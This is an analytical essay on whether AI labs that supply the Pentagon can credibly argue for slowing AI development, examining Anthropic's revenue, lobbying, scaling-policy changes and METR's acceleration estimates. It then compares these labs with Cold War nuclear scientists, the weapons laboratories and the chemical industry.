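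The China premise supports both speed and restraint, but speed comes first. A government can start building a lead today without anybody's agreement. Before it can use that lead to slow down, it has to measure the lead, decide that it is large enough, and trust that China isn't catching up undetected. Neither Anthropic nor the government has said how large a lead would be enough, so an official can always say "not yet". The argument about China weakens a lab's case for restraint more than the contracts do, and a lab could keep making that argument even if it gave up all its Pentagon work.

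### How much money is at stake?

The best figures on defence revenue come from Anthropic's lawsuits in March, when the company had a strong incentive to show large losses. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, told the courts he had expected annual recurring revenue from government customers to exceed $500 million in 2026. He said more than $150 million of that depended on existing and expected Defense Department contracts.

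Those are small sums for Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion. The public sector would then supply about 1% of revenue and the Defense Department about 0.3%, even if Anthropic had kept all the business it expected. Ramasamy projected that government sales would reach billions of dollars within five years, so the share could have grown, but the rest of the company was growing quickly too.

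Anthropic's commercial commitments are far larger. In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. At $500 million a year, that would take 1,600 years to pay. He also reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei's September essay gives AI self-improvement as a main reason to slow down.

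The public sector's share of revenue understates the government's hold over a lab, because angry officials can frighten away other customers. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that Defense Department work accounted for only hundreds of millions of the billions of dollars the company feared losing in 2026. The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million, and one financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still warning investors in October that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

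That gives a lab a strong reason not to offend the government, which in 2026 meant not hindering faster AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown anyway, during the litigation.

The 2025 Pentagon agreements were too small to matter much to Google's finances either. xAI may be the exception, because it is now part of SpaceX, which launches satellites for the US military.

### Does military use make the state want speed?

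Armed forces usually take years to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, so a few months' delay in research makes little difference to them. But Anthropic argues in *2028* that when an AI model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, its government can deploy it "in weeks, not years". If that's right, delaying a training run by six months delays a military capability by nearly as much, so a defence ministry has much more to lose from a slowdown.

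In June the Pentagon promised its forces a range of AI systems to achieve "true decision superiority", Fortune (2026) reported. Superiority depends on what the adversary has, so no level of capability is ever enough. Even people who sided with Anthropic used this reasoning. In *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, Minevich (2026) objected to the designation because it might weaken America's most advanced AI company when the country needed it most.

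The state would probably want AI developed almost as fast even if careful labs stayed out of national security work. OpenAI, Google and xAI were available when Anthropic left, and the department's demand for AI didn't fall. A general-purpose model also has military value whether or not its developer bids for defence work. Officials wanted Mythos because it was good at finding flaws in software, an ability that many commercial customers want too.

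The labs' usual reply, that refusing the work would leave it to less careful suppliers, therefore has some merit. But Anthropic didn't treat it as decisive. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to a provider "willing to meet its demands", according to the legal complaint quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*. It preferred handing the work to a less restrictive supplier to doing it on those terms. That was a decent offer to a customer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that careful labs must keep military work so that others don't get it.

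### What the labs did about binding rules

As in the two-lab game, a lab that sincerely wants AI to slow down may keep racing until a rule binds its competitors. A lab's behaviour towards rules is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than the speed at which it develops AI.

OpenAI's record is mixed. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published the week of Amodei's September essay, New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Days later, Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators voluntarily, an arrangement that has much in common with such audits.

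OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, called the lack of such a policy "the big issue". These safeguards don't address the complaint about audits. Bores is a critic of the industry, and OpenAI may have had good objections to how legislators drafted the proposals. But a company can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient, which it can't do with a law.

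Anthropic is responsible for the wording of its own federal bill, which leaked after the company shared it with Congress. Mowshowitz describes the draft as stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that some of the wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He also thought the bill set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block one.

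If Calvin is right, the bill would have weakened the most convincing part of Anthropic's programme, the government's power to block or reverse a release. A company can sincerely prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules, but that preference is reassuring only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Amodei replied to Calvin, accepting that Anthropic could have handled the bill better but listing things that had lost the company money or goodwill. These included the clash with the Pentagon, a delay to Mythos, strong filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also cited SB 53, California's law on safety disclosures by frontier labs, and says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. SB 53 is better evidence than an essay because it is a law that binds Anthropic, but it requires much less than a slowdown would.

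The evidence most relevant to the pace of AI development is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Calvin also criticised a separate "frontier compliance framework", saying it contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally, where they speed up its research. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's older view that a pause by one lab merely changes who is in front also weighs against slowing alone.

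That explanation is coherent, and a sincere lab in a race might well make the same change. But Anthropic had bound itself with a promise about speed, then withdrew it when it might soon have mattered. In the same month, it risked billions of dollars to keep two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

In November Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such a limit would constrain the business plan in Anthropic's S-1, so supporting a strict version in Congress would be much stronger evidence than anything in the leaked draft.

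### Twice as fast

During this debate, evaluators from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how quickly it was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

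The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing some of the research. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

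*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's essay. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The contrast is less damning than it looks, because METR's comparison covers the year since October 2025, most of it before the essay, and Amodei had given this acceleration as his first reason for slowing down. METR's work supports his account of the problem, but it gives no sign that Anthropic has begun to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that it won't.

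Anthropic's disclosure of the acceleration is more troubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which explains the public wording, but "about two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

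The public knows about this gap only because Anthropic gave METR access, which counts in the company's favour. It did so just before selling shares, though news that its models were improving faster may have pleased investors. Anthropic also kept the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason makes sense whether a lab wants AI to slow down or wants to protect its trade secrets.

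### Defence work or the race itself?

None of the nine complaints on Calvin's list against Anthropic is about supplying the military. They include designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up research, and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the chips, the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business that predates his call for a slowdown. The Pentagon appears only on Amodei's list, as something to Anthropic's credit.

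Other critics also focus on commerce. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow and has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei isn't concerned enough to delay the sale of shares, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the state can punish a bank. METR can't punish Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, also objected to the race with OpenAI.

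Amodei doesn't entirely disagree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he wrote that, after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". In November he said Anthropic's strategy of setting an example works best when the company is ahead, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic would face that tension even if it had never dealt with the Pentagon.

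Anthropic's credibility problem comes mostly from racing commercially. Giving up all its government customers would cut its revenue by perhaps 1%, and it would still have to answer to shareholders, pay for computing and compete with OpenAI. Most of the complaints on Calvin's list would be much weaker if Anthropic accepted a binding limit on how fast its models improve, even if it kept those customers. Defence work adds to the problem mainly when the lab sells military AI by arguing that America must not fall behind, because officials can use the same argument to reject a slowdown.

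## What happened to weapons scientists who argued for limits?

Every lab that does defence work is also competing commercially, so its record can't show how much the defence work alone harms its credibility. The physicists who designed nuclear weapons during the Cold War are a cleaner test because they armed a state and argued for limits on what they had built, but usually had no commercial interest in it.

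| Scientist | What he built | Limit he sought | Access | What changed | What it cost him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | The first atomic bombs, as director of Los Alamos | No hydrogen bomb | Chaired the main scientific panel on atomic weapons | Nothing; Truman overruled the panel | His security clearance |
| Hans Bethe | Theory for the atomic and hydrogen bombs | No hydrogen bomb, then a test ban and limits on missile defence | Presidential adviser | A method for monitoring tests; support for a 1972 treaty | A close friendship and lasting regret |
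| Herbert York | Tactical weapons, as director of Livermore | A ban on all nuclear tests | White House, Pentagon, chief negotiator | No treaty | Some criticism from colleagues |
| Andrei Sakharov | Soviet hydrogen bombs | A ban on tests that spread fallout | Could address Khrushchev directly | Helped bring about the 1963 treaty | Little at first; later his job and his freedom |
| Joseph Rotblat | Part of the atomic bomb project, until 1944 | No bomb once Germany had given up | None after he left | Nothing in the project | Suspicion of spying |

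### Oppenheimer's advice and his clearance

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked Oppenheimer's panel whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb uses that explosion to fuse light ones. Its designers can make it more powerful, almost without limit, by adding cheap fuel.

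The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort to develop a hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present wanted to make that effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, favored conditional restraint and wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to build it. Other countries could probably detect a violation, because nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without exploding one.

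The same report urged the commission to study how to produce more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. This supported the case for restraint, because the members argued that America's stock of atomic bombs was enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, so the country could safely do without a hydrogen bomb of its own. Amodei similarly uses the American lead over China to show how much slowing is safe. The committee's case was easier to make because officials could count atomic bombs.

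President Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme anyway in January 1950. In the 1970s, York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of comparable design three years after the United States did, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990). The Americans also tested a purely atomic bomb of 500 kilotons in November 1952, more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. So the United States could probably have waited. But in 1949 nobody knew how far ahead it was, and the committee had thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would succeed within a decade, when in fact they took six years. Sakharov's memoirs indicate that the pledge would have failed too, because Soviet leaders would never have considered it.

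The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and held a hearing the next spring. In an exchange printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, Oppenheimer first said that the panel's opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent". When the commission's lawyer read Oppenheimer's own words back to him, he admitted that the panel had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

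The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) permanently withdrew J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in June. The commissioners cited his Communist associations and his "character", including lies he had told a security officer in 1943. They also wrote that neither they nor the hearing board had attached importance to his views on the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to believe, because the board's majority had listed his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme among its four grounds for recommending against clearance. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes the majority's worry that his advice did not necessarily serve "the strongest offensive military interests of the country". In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

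One of the commission's complaints does have merit. Oppenheimer had called the panel "surprisingly unanimous", but he had a letter from an absent member, Glenn Seaborg, saying he could not conclude that the country should hold back. The panel's report didn't mention the letter. People who ask for restraint need to disclose the evidence against restraint, or their opponents will find it later.

Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, so his case is weak evidence about the consequences of dissent alone. His advice also did little to obstruct the hydrogen bomb. Bethe told the board in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there had been no delay, because in January 1950 nobody had a clear technical programme to follow.

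### Bethe and the argument for staying

Bethe ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In April 1950 he attacked the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American* as a "weapon of total annihilation". He then went back to Los Alamos, hoping to prove that nobody could build it. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Bethe led the theoretical work on it.

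Hans Bethe explained his work on the bomb in terms that a lab selling to the Pentagon could also use. If he didn't do it, somebody else would, and by staying near Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament". *Hans Bethe (1906-2005)* (Garwin and von Hippel, 2005) quotes him adding, "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist."

Bethe did become an influential advocate of arms control. In 1957 he joined President Eisenhower's new Science Advisory Committee and proposed a study of whether the United States could verify a ban on nuclear tests. He chaired the resulting panel, which produced the first design for a monitoring system. According to the Forum on Physics & Society, the panel's report led to a 1958 Geneva conference of experts from eight countries. The experts agreed on a network of 180 seismic stations, which they thought could detect underground explosions above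 five kilotons.

It is less clear that Bethe had to work on the hydrogen bomb to get onto Eisenhower's committee. He was one of the leading physicists in the world and had helped design the first atomic bombs, so he would probably have been chosen anyway. His official standing was also limited. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) reports that he went to Geneva only as an adviser to the American delegation because opponents of a test ban objected to him.

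Teller and his colleagues then found a way to cheat on a test ban by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, which would shake the earth up to 70 times less. Bethe was sceptical, but he worked through the physics himself and concluded that Teller was right in principle. This badly hurt the test ban, which Bethe supported. It also gave officials good reason to trust his other findings, because he had accepted a result that went against his own cause, just as a general does when he rejects a weapon.

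Bethe's later campaign against missile defence relied less on his official position. In 1968 he and Richard Garwin published an article, after a security review, explaining how an attacker could overwhelm the planned American system with decoys. Physicists around the country used it to brief their communities and Congress. Support for the system fell, which helped push President Nixon towards the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Bethe knew what to look for because he had been an insider, but publishing the argument allowed people who didn't trust him to check it.

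Bethe never stopped regretting the hydrogen bomb, which he called "a calamity" in 1954. In 1995 he asked all scientists in all countries to stop working on new nuclear weapons. If they all stopped, that would resolve his earlier worry that somebody else would do the work.

### York and the home bureaucracy

York became the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, in 1952 at age 30. He recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1986* that Livermore pushed small, light bombs for tactical use.

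Unlike Bethe, York had few doubts while he was building weapons. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1988*, he traces his change of mind to two jobs in government. At the White House after 1957, he learned that Eisenhower considered military strength half of national security and diplomacy the other half. At the Pentagon, where he directed research, he concluded that the country was losing security while gaining military power, and that the problem had no technical solution.

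York also heard pitches from contractors and scientists who had analysed the intelligence themselves, decided what the threat was and invented a remedy to sell him. He thought most of them were sincere. A lab that warns officials about China and offers them AI to deal with it is in much the same position. York's experience suggests that officials should discount the warning without assuming it is dishonest.

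In 1979 President Carter put York in charge of the American side in talks on a comprehensive test ban, which would have covered underground tests too. York had excellent credentials, but he found the arguments within Washington more heated than those with the Russians. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* describes how the debate had shifted from whether the United States could catch Soviet cheating to whether its own bombs would stay reliable without tests. The directors of both weapons laboratories, who also had the authority of inside knowledge, had made the reliability argument against the ban to Carter in person in 1978.

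The talks ended without a treaty. The Week's *Herbert York* quotes York blaming the world situation, which "just wouldn't support it". The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 probably made a treaty harder to reach.

York suffered little for arguing for limits. Some former colleagues thought he had strayed a long way from his old views, but he kept advising governments and received the Fermi Award, a high official honour for nuclear scientists, according to the Department of Energy's *Herbert F. York, 2000*. He had also stopped making weapons in 1961, after a heart attack and a change of administration, according to a summary of his *Making weapons, talking peace*, so he had no weapons programme of his own to defend by the time he negotiated.

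### Sakharov's two chairs

Sakharov built weapons and campaigned for limits at the same time. His ideas were the basis for the first two Soviet hydrogen bombs. The second, tested in 1955 at half its designed power, killed a soldier and a small girl. *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) describes the test as the experience that changed him. Sakharov recalls in his memoirs that at a banquet that evening he proposed a toast that such bombs should never explode over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others.

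In 1957 the head of the Soviet atomic programme asked Sakharov to write an article denouncing America's "clean" hydrogen bomb. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov calculated that one megaton from such a bomb would release enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, and he concluded that anyone who ran the tests was responsible for those deaths. His estimate assumes that even tiny doses of radiation cause harm in proportion to their size, which scientists still dispute.

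When Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to resume testing, Sakharov was the only scientist at the Kremlin meeting to object openly. He then helped prepare the tests, which included the Tsar Bomba, the largest explosion ever set off. His team had developed the bomb, which released about 50 megatons, mostly from fusion, so by his own estimate it would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

In 1962 Andrei Sakharov tried and failed to stop a nuclear test that he considered technically pointless. He put his head on the table and wept. He concluded that "you can't sit on two chairs," yet he stayed at the weapons laboratory because he thought his presence might be decisive in some later crisis.

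Talks on a full test ban had stalled over how to monitor underground explosions, and the Americans had offered to ban only the tests that anyone could detect, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Sakharov urged Soviet leaders to accept, and in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty. His concern seems to have contributed to the Soviet decision, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says. Sakharov.space, a website about his life, says that the breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev. That is probably too generous, because Adamskii, in *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, describes a wider effort by theorists at the same laboratory, and Khrushchev had his own reasons to want an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis.

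Sakharov suffered little for campaigning for a test ban. The Soviet authorities tolerated his private objections for years, but they removed him from secret work in 1968 after his essay criticising the arms race and Soviet censorship was published abroad. They exiled him to the closed city of Gorky from 1980 to 1986.

### Rotblat, who left

The Polish physicist Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

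Most of his colleagues stayed even after the rival that started the race was out of it, though many had joined for the same reason he had. Some told him they wanted to see whether the theory worked, others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying, which he discredited by checking its dates. They still made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to say instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

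So other people learned nothing from his sacrifice. Even a great sacrifice is a signal only if others can see it and know the reason for it. Amodei, by contrast, published his reasons for Anthropic's refusal in February 2026.

Rotblat later gained influence by helping to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately to discuss nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls him the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds.

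### What made the advice count?

Two political scientists have studied how much these advocates influenced policy. In a 1992 article, Emanuel Adler argued that American scientists and strategists developed the main ideas of arms control before governments wanted them, and that officials later adopted them and spread them to the Soviet side. His main example is the 1972 missile defence treaty. Because Adler starts from a success, the ideas behind it look powerful. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows Soviet scientists and their Western contacts through several disputes, including the one over testing. He argues that their influence depended heavily on the structure of the state. Few people could reach the Soviet leader, but a leader who agreed with them could act at once. Many more people could get a hearing in Washington, but many more could also block a decision.

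That fits Sakharov's success in 1963 and York's failure in 1981. It is discouraging for American labs, because they have plenty of access to their government, but opponents of a rule have many chances to stop it.

Technical knowledge helped, even when it wasn't secret. Sakharov's fallout estimate used available biological data, but was harder to dismiss because a bomb designer had made it. An official request for advice helped less than one might expect. The government formally consulted both Oppenheimer and Bethe, but Bethe was advising Eisenhower, who already wanted a test ban, while Oppenheimer was advising Truman, who was under heavy pressure to answer the Soviet bomb.

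Scientists' willingness to lose standing seems to have done almost nothing to help them win limits on weapons. Oppenheimer lost his clearance years after he had lost the argument, and Bethe and York stayed influential partly because they kept theirs. Officials mostly believed these men were sincere but doubted their judgement, so sacrificing their standing could prove little. Labs have to overcome doubts about both their sincerity and their judgement, so sacrifice should matter more for them than it did for the physicists.

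Verification mattered most. The 1963 treaty covered the tests that each side could detect from outside and left out those it couldn't. But others may not join a limit even if they can check it. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests unilaterally in August 1985, and the next year American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) recounts that Eisenhower had joined an earlier Soviet moratorium after five months. The Reagan administration never joined Gorbachev's, and Soviet testing resumed in 1987.

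### Did they mostly make the arms race respectable?

Some critics think that scientists like Bethe did more to help the arms race than to restrain it. Alva Myrdal, who negotiated on disarmament for Sweden, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers used arms control to manage their rivalry and had no serious intention of ending it. On this view, the insiders helped governments appear morally concerned while the laboratories continued their weapons work.

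The 1963 treaty is good evidence for Myrdal's view. Kennedy won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. The public had objected to testing mainly because of fallout, so the treaty also reduced the pressure for a full ban. Even Garwin and Gottfried, who admired Bethe, write that the treaty "did little to slow the nuclear arms race".

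But Sakharov mainly wanted to stop the fallout, and the treaty largely did. He estimated that preventing another 100 megatons of explosions in the atmosphere would save 660,000 lives. The critics are also wrong to assume that governments needed the scientists' approval. In 1949 the country's most eminent advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme, and Truman ordered one three months later.

Weapons scientists who argued for limits from the inside helped to stop the most dangerous kind of testing but hardly slowed the development of weapons. The critics are therefore right about the pace of the arms race, but less so about the harm it did. The AI labs' dealings with the Pentagon have had similarly mixed results so far.

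### Where the comparison with a lab fails

A lab has more power than any of these scientists had, because it owns its models and decides when to train the next one. The state owned the bombs, so Oppenheimer could advise Truman against a weapon but could not withhold it, and nobody could reasonably ask why he didn't just stop. A lab has more to explain when it doesn't use its power.

A lab also has far more to lose than those scientists did. The 1949 committee could point out that the hydrogen bomb had no known peaceful use, so no company would have lost a customer if it had been abandoned. But most of what a frontier lab sells is for peaceful use. Rotblat moved into medical physics and Bethe always had a chair at Cornell, while a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments has no similar fallback.

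The physicists owned no shares, but they still weren't disinterested. In *Herbert York (1921-2009)*, Magraw (2009) recounts that York thought supporters of the arms race wanted self-esteem more than money, because they believed they were serving an almost holy cause. The people who run AI labs do own shares, and they may also feel this way about their work.

The physicists had one great advantage in proposing limits, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion by the shaking of the ground and, if it is above ground, by collecting its debris. From outside, an AI training run is hard to distinguish from any other heavy use of a data centre. Governments that wanted a treaty on training would probably need to let inspectors in, and disagreement over inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty.

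## What happened to organisations that supplied the military and backed limits?

Organisations with budgets or sales at stake are a closer comparison for an AI company than the physicists, who had reputations and jobs to lose but no customers. The American nuclear weapons laboratories, the American chemical industry and Microsoft all supplied the military at some point, and all came to support limits in their own field. DuPont, which made chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also came to support limits, though in a civilian market. All four had their own interests at stake, but two of them backed treaties that worked.

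### The weapons laboratories' price

Los Alamos and Livermore design America's nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers the other parts of each weapon. Laboratory directors resisted test bans for decades, including the one President Carter sought. Robinson, who directed Sandia, gave a technical reason in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999). He thought that engineers should test any complicated machine whole, and that a nuclear weapon matters far more than a car. Testing was also a large part of the laboratories' work, so their advice also served their interests.

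Congress suspended nuclear testing in 1992. In the defence act for fiscal 1994, it set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain nuclear weapons without exploding them (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017). Scientists would rely on supercomputer simulations, laboratory experiments and close inspection of ageing parts. In August 1995, President Clinton decided to seek a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban even the smallest nuclear test explosion. He said that assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had made the decision possible (Clinton, 1995, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

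Robinson describes how the White House obtained those assurances. Officials asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" The directors wouldn't guarantee that the weapons would stay reliable, so the White House offered one provision after another to meet their concerns. These became six safeguards:

- a long-term stewardship programme
- modern laboratories
- the ability to resume testing
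- research on monitoring the treaty
- better intelligence on foreign nuclear activity
- the right to leave the treaty if the directors and cabinet secretaries could no longer certify a critical weapon

Robinson considered the last of these the most important concession "by far" and recalled that the White House agreed to it "somewhat to our dismay". The phrase suggests that some directors had hoped the White House would refuse, though he may only have meant surprise.

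The Congressional Budget Office's *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (1997) estimated planned spending at about $4 billion a year and found that three of the four alternatives it examined would cost less. Physics Today (1997) reported that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, considered the programme an expensive political payoff to the laboratories' scientists. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked in Clinton's White House, said it was about "preserving the weapons-designer community". Robinson's own account gives the critics some support, because it describes an exchange. But Congress had created the programme before the 1995 bargain, and once testing stopped, somebody had to find another way to check the weapons.

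The three directors testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Speaking for Livermore, Tarter (1999) said in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* that a strongly supported programme had "an excellent chance" of success. He added that the new tools had to be ready within about a decade, before the people who had run real tests retired, and that the programme had every year received less money than it requested. Speaking for Los Alamos, Browne (1999) said in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* that he was also confident given strong support, but that budget shortfalls and a growing workload were reducing his confidence each year.

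Robinson went furthest, calling any claim that the directors supported the treaty unconditionally "incomplete and misleading". After four years, none of the officials who had negotiated the safeguards was still in post. After the 1963 treaty, the budget for staying ready to resume tests had fallen by about half each year. An administration can promise money in return for support, but it can't make later Congresses pay, so a supplier has good reason to keep its support conditional. The directors also had to report on the weapons every year, which gave them a chance to ask for more.

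Robinson had negotiated testing agreements with the Soviet Union, and he argued that nobody could verify a ban at zero yield. The planned monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. If the United States obeyed strictly while others tested below that level, it would be at "an intolerable disadvantage". He preferred a limit at the smallest explosion that monitors could detect. That would have been easier to verify, but it would have let American laboratories resume very small tests, which he thought could be useful for some designs.

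The Senate rejected the treaty six days later by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 short of the 67 it needed. Opponents could point to the state of the programme, and in *Senate Floor Speech*, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison called the new diagnostic tools "still unbuilt and unproven". But the directors probably didn't decide the outcome. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reports that the treaty was far short of the votes it needed and that many senators on both sides wanted to postpone the decision. The Senate had scheduled the vote by unanimous consent, so a few senators could block a delay. Six former defence secretaries also opposed the treaty, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record (2000).

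The laboratories kept their funding. Four months after the vote, Gioconda (2000) asked Congress for $4.594 billion for the next year, 6.3% more than the comparable figure for the year before. The United States still wasn't testing, so the work remained necessary. But the funding had bought only qualified support for the treaty, and the laboratories would receive it whether or not the treaty passed. For the next 25 years, the directors kept reporting that the weapons needed no nuclear test, which means either that they had been too cautious in 1999 or that the money was well spent.

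### A chemical industry that asked for more inspections

The chemical industry had opposed arms control too. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, recounts that companies involved in making poison gas in the First World War successfully lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The United States ratified it only in 1975.

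Three years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of the country's chemical production capacity, began supporting a worldwide ban on the weapons themselves. The industry no longer made them, so it had no sales to protect. It also wanted to help write the treaty rather than live with one written by others. Its image had suffered badly from the Vietnam War, in which American forces used napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange.

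In 1990 Occidental and Mobay went further and refused to sell the Army thionyl chloride, an ingredient of pesticides, plastics and the nerve agent sarin. A Mobay spokesman told Time that such sales were "not ethical". The two companies were the only American firms that made enough of the chemical. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reports that production at the Army's plant in Arkansas had stopped and that the Pentagon was considering using a 40-year-old law to force the companies to sell. This was the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026.

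The firms gave up little by refusing, since the Army wanted only 160,000 pounds (about 73 tonnes). Mobay's German parent company was also under investigation over exports to Iran, so a sale would have looked especially bad. But the refusal had an effect because the Army had no other domestic supplier. That June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons, so the Army no longer needed the ingredient.

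Verifying a ban was difficult because ordinary factories can make chemical weapons. A solvent in ballpoint ink turns into mustard agent in a single step. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals by how dangerous and how common they are. A plant must report as little as 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals, but it only has to report widely used ones at 30 tonnes or more. Inspectors give one to five days' notice of routine visits.

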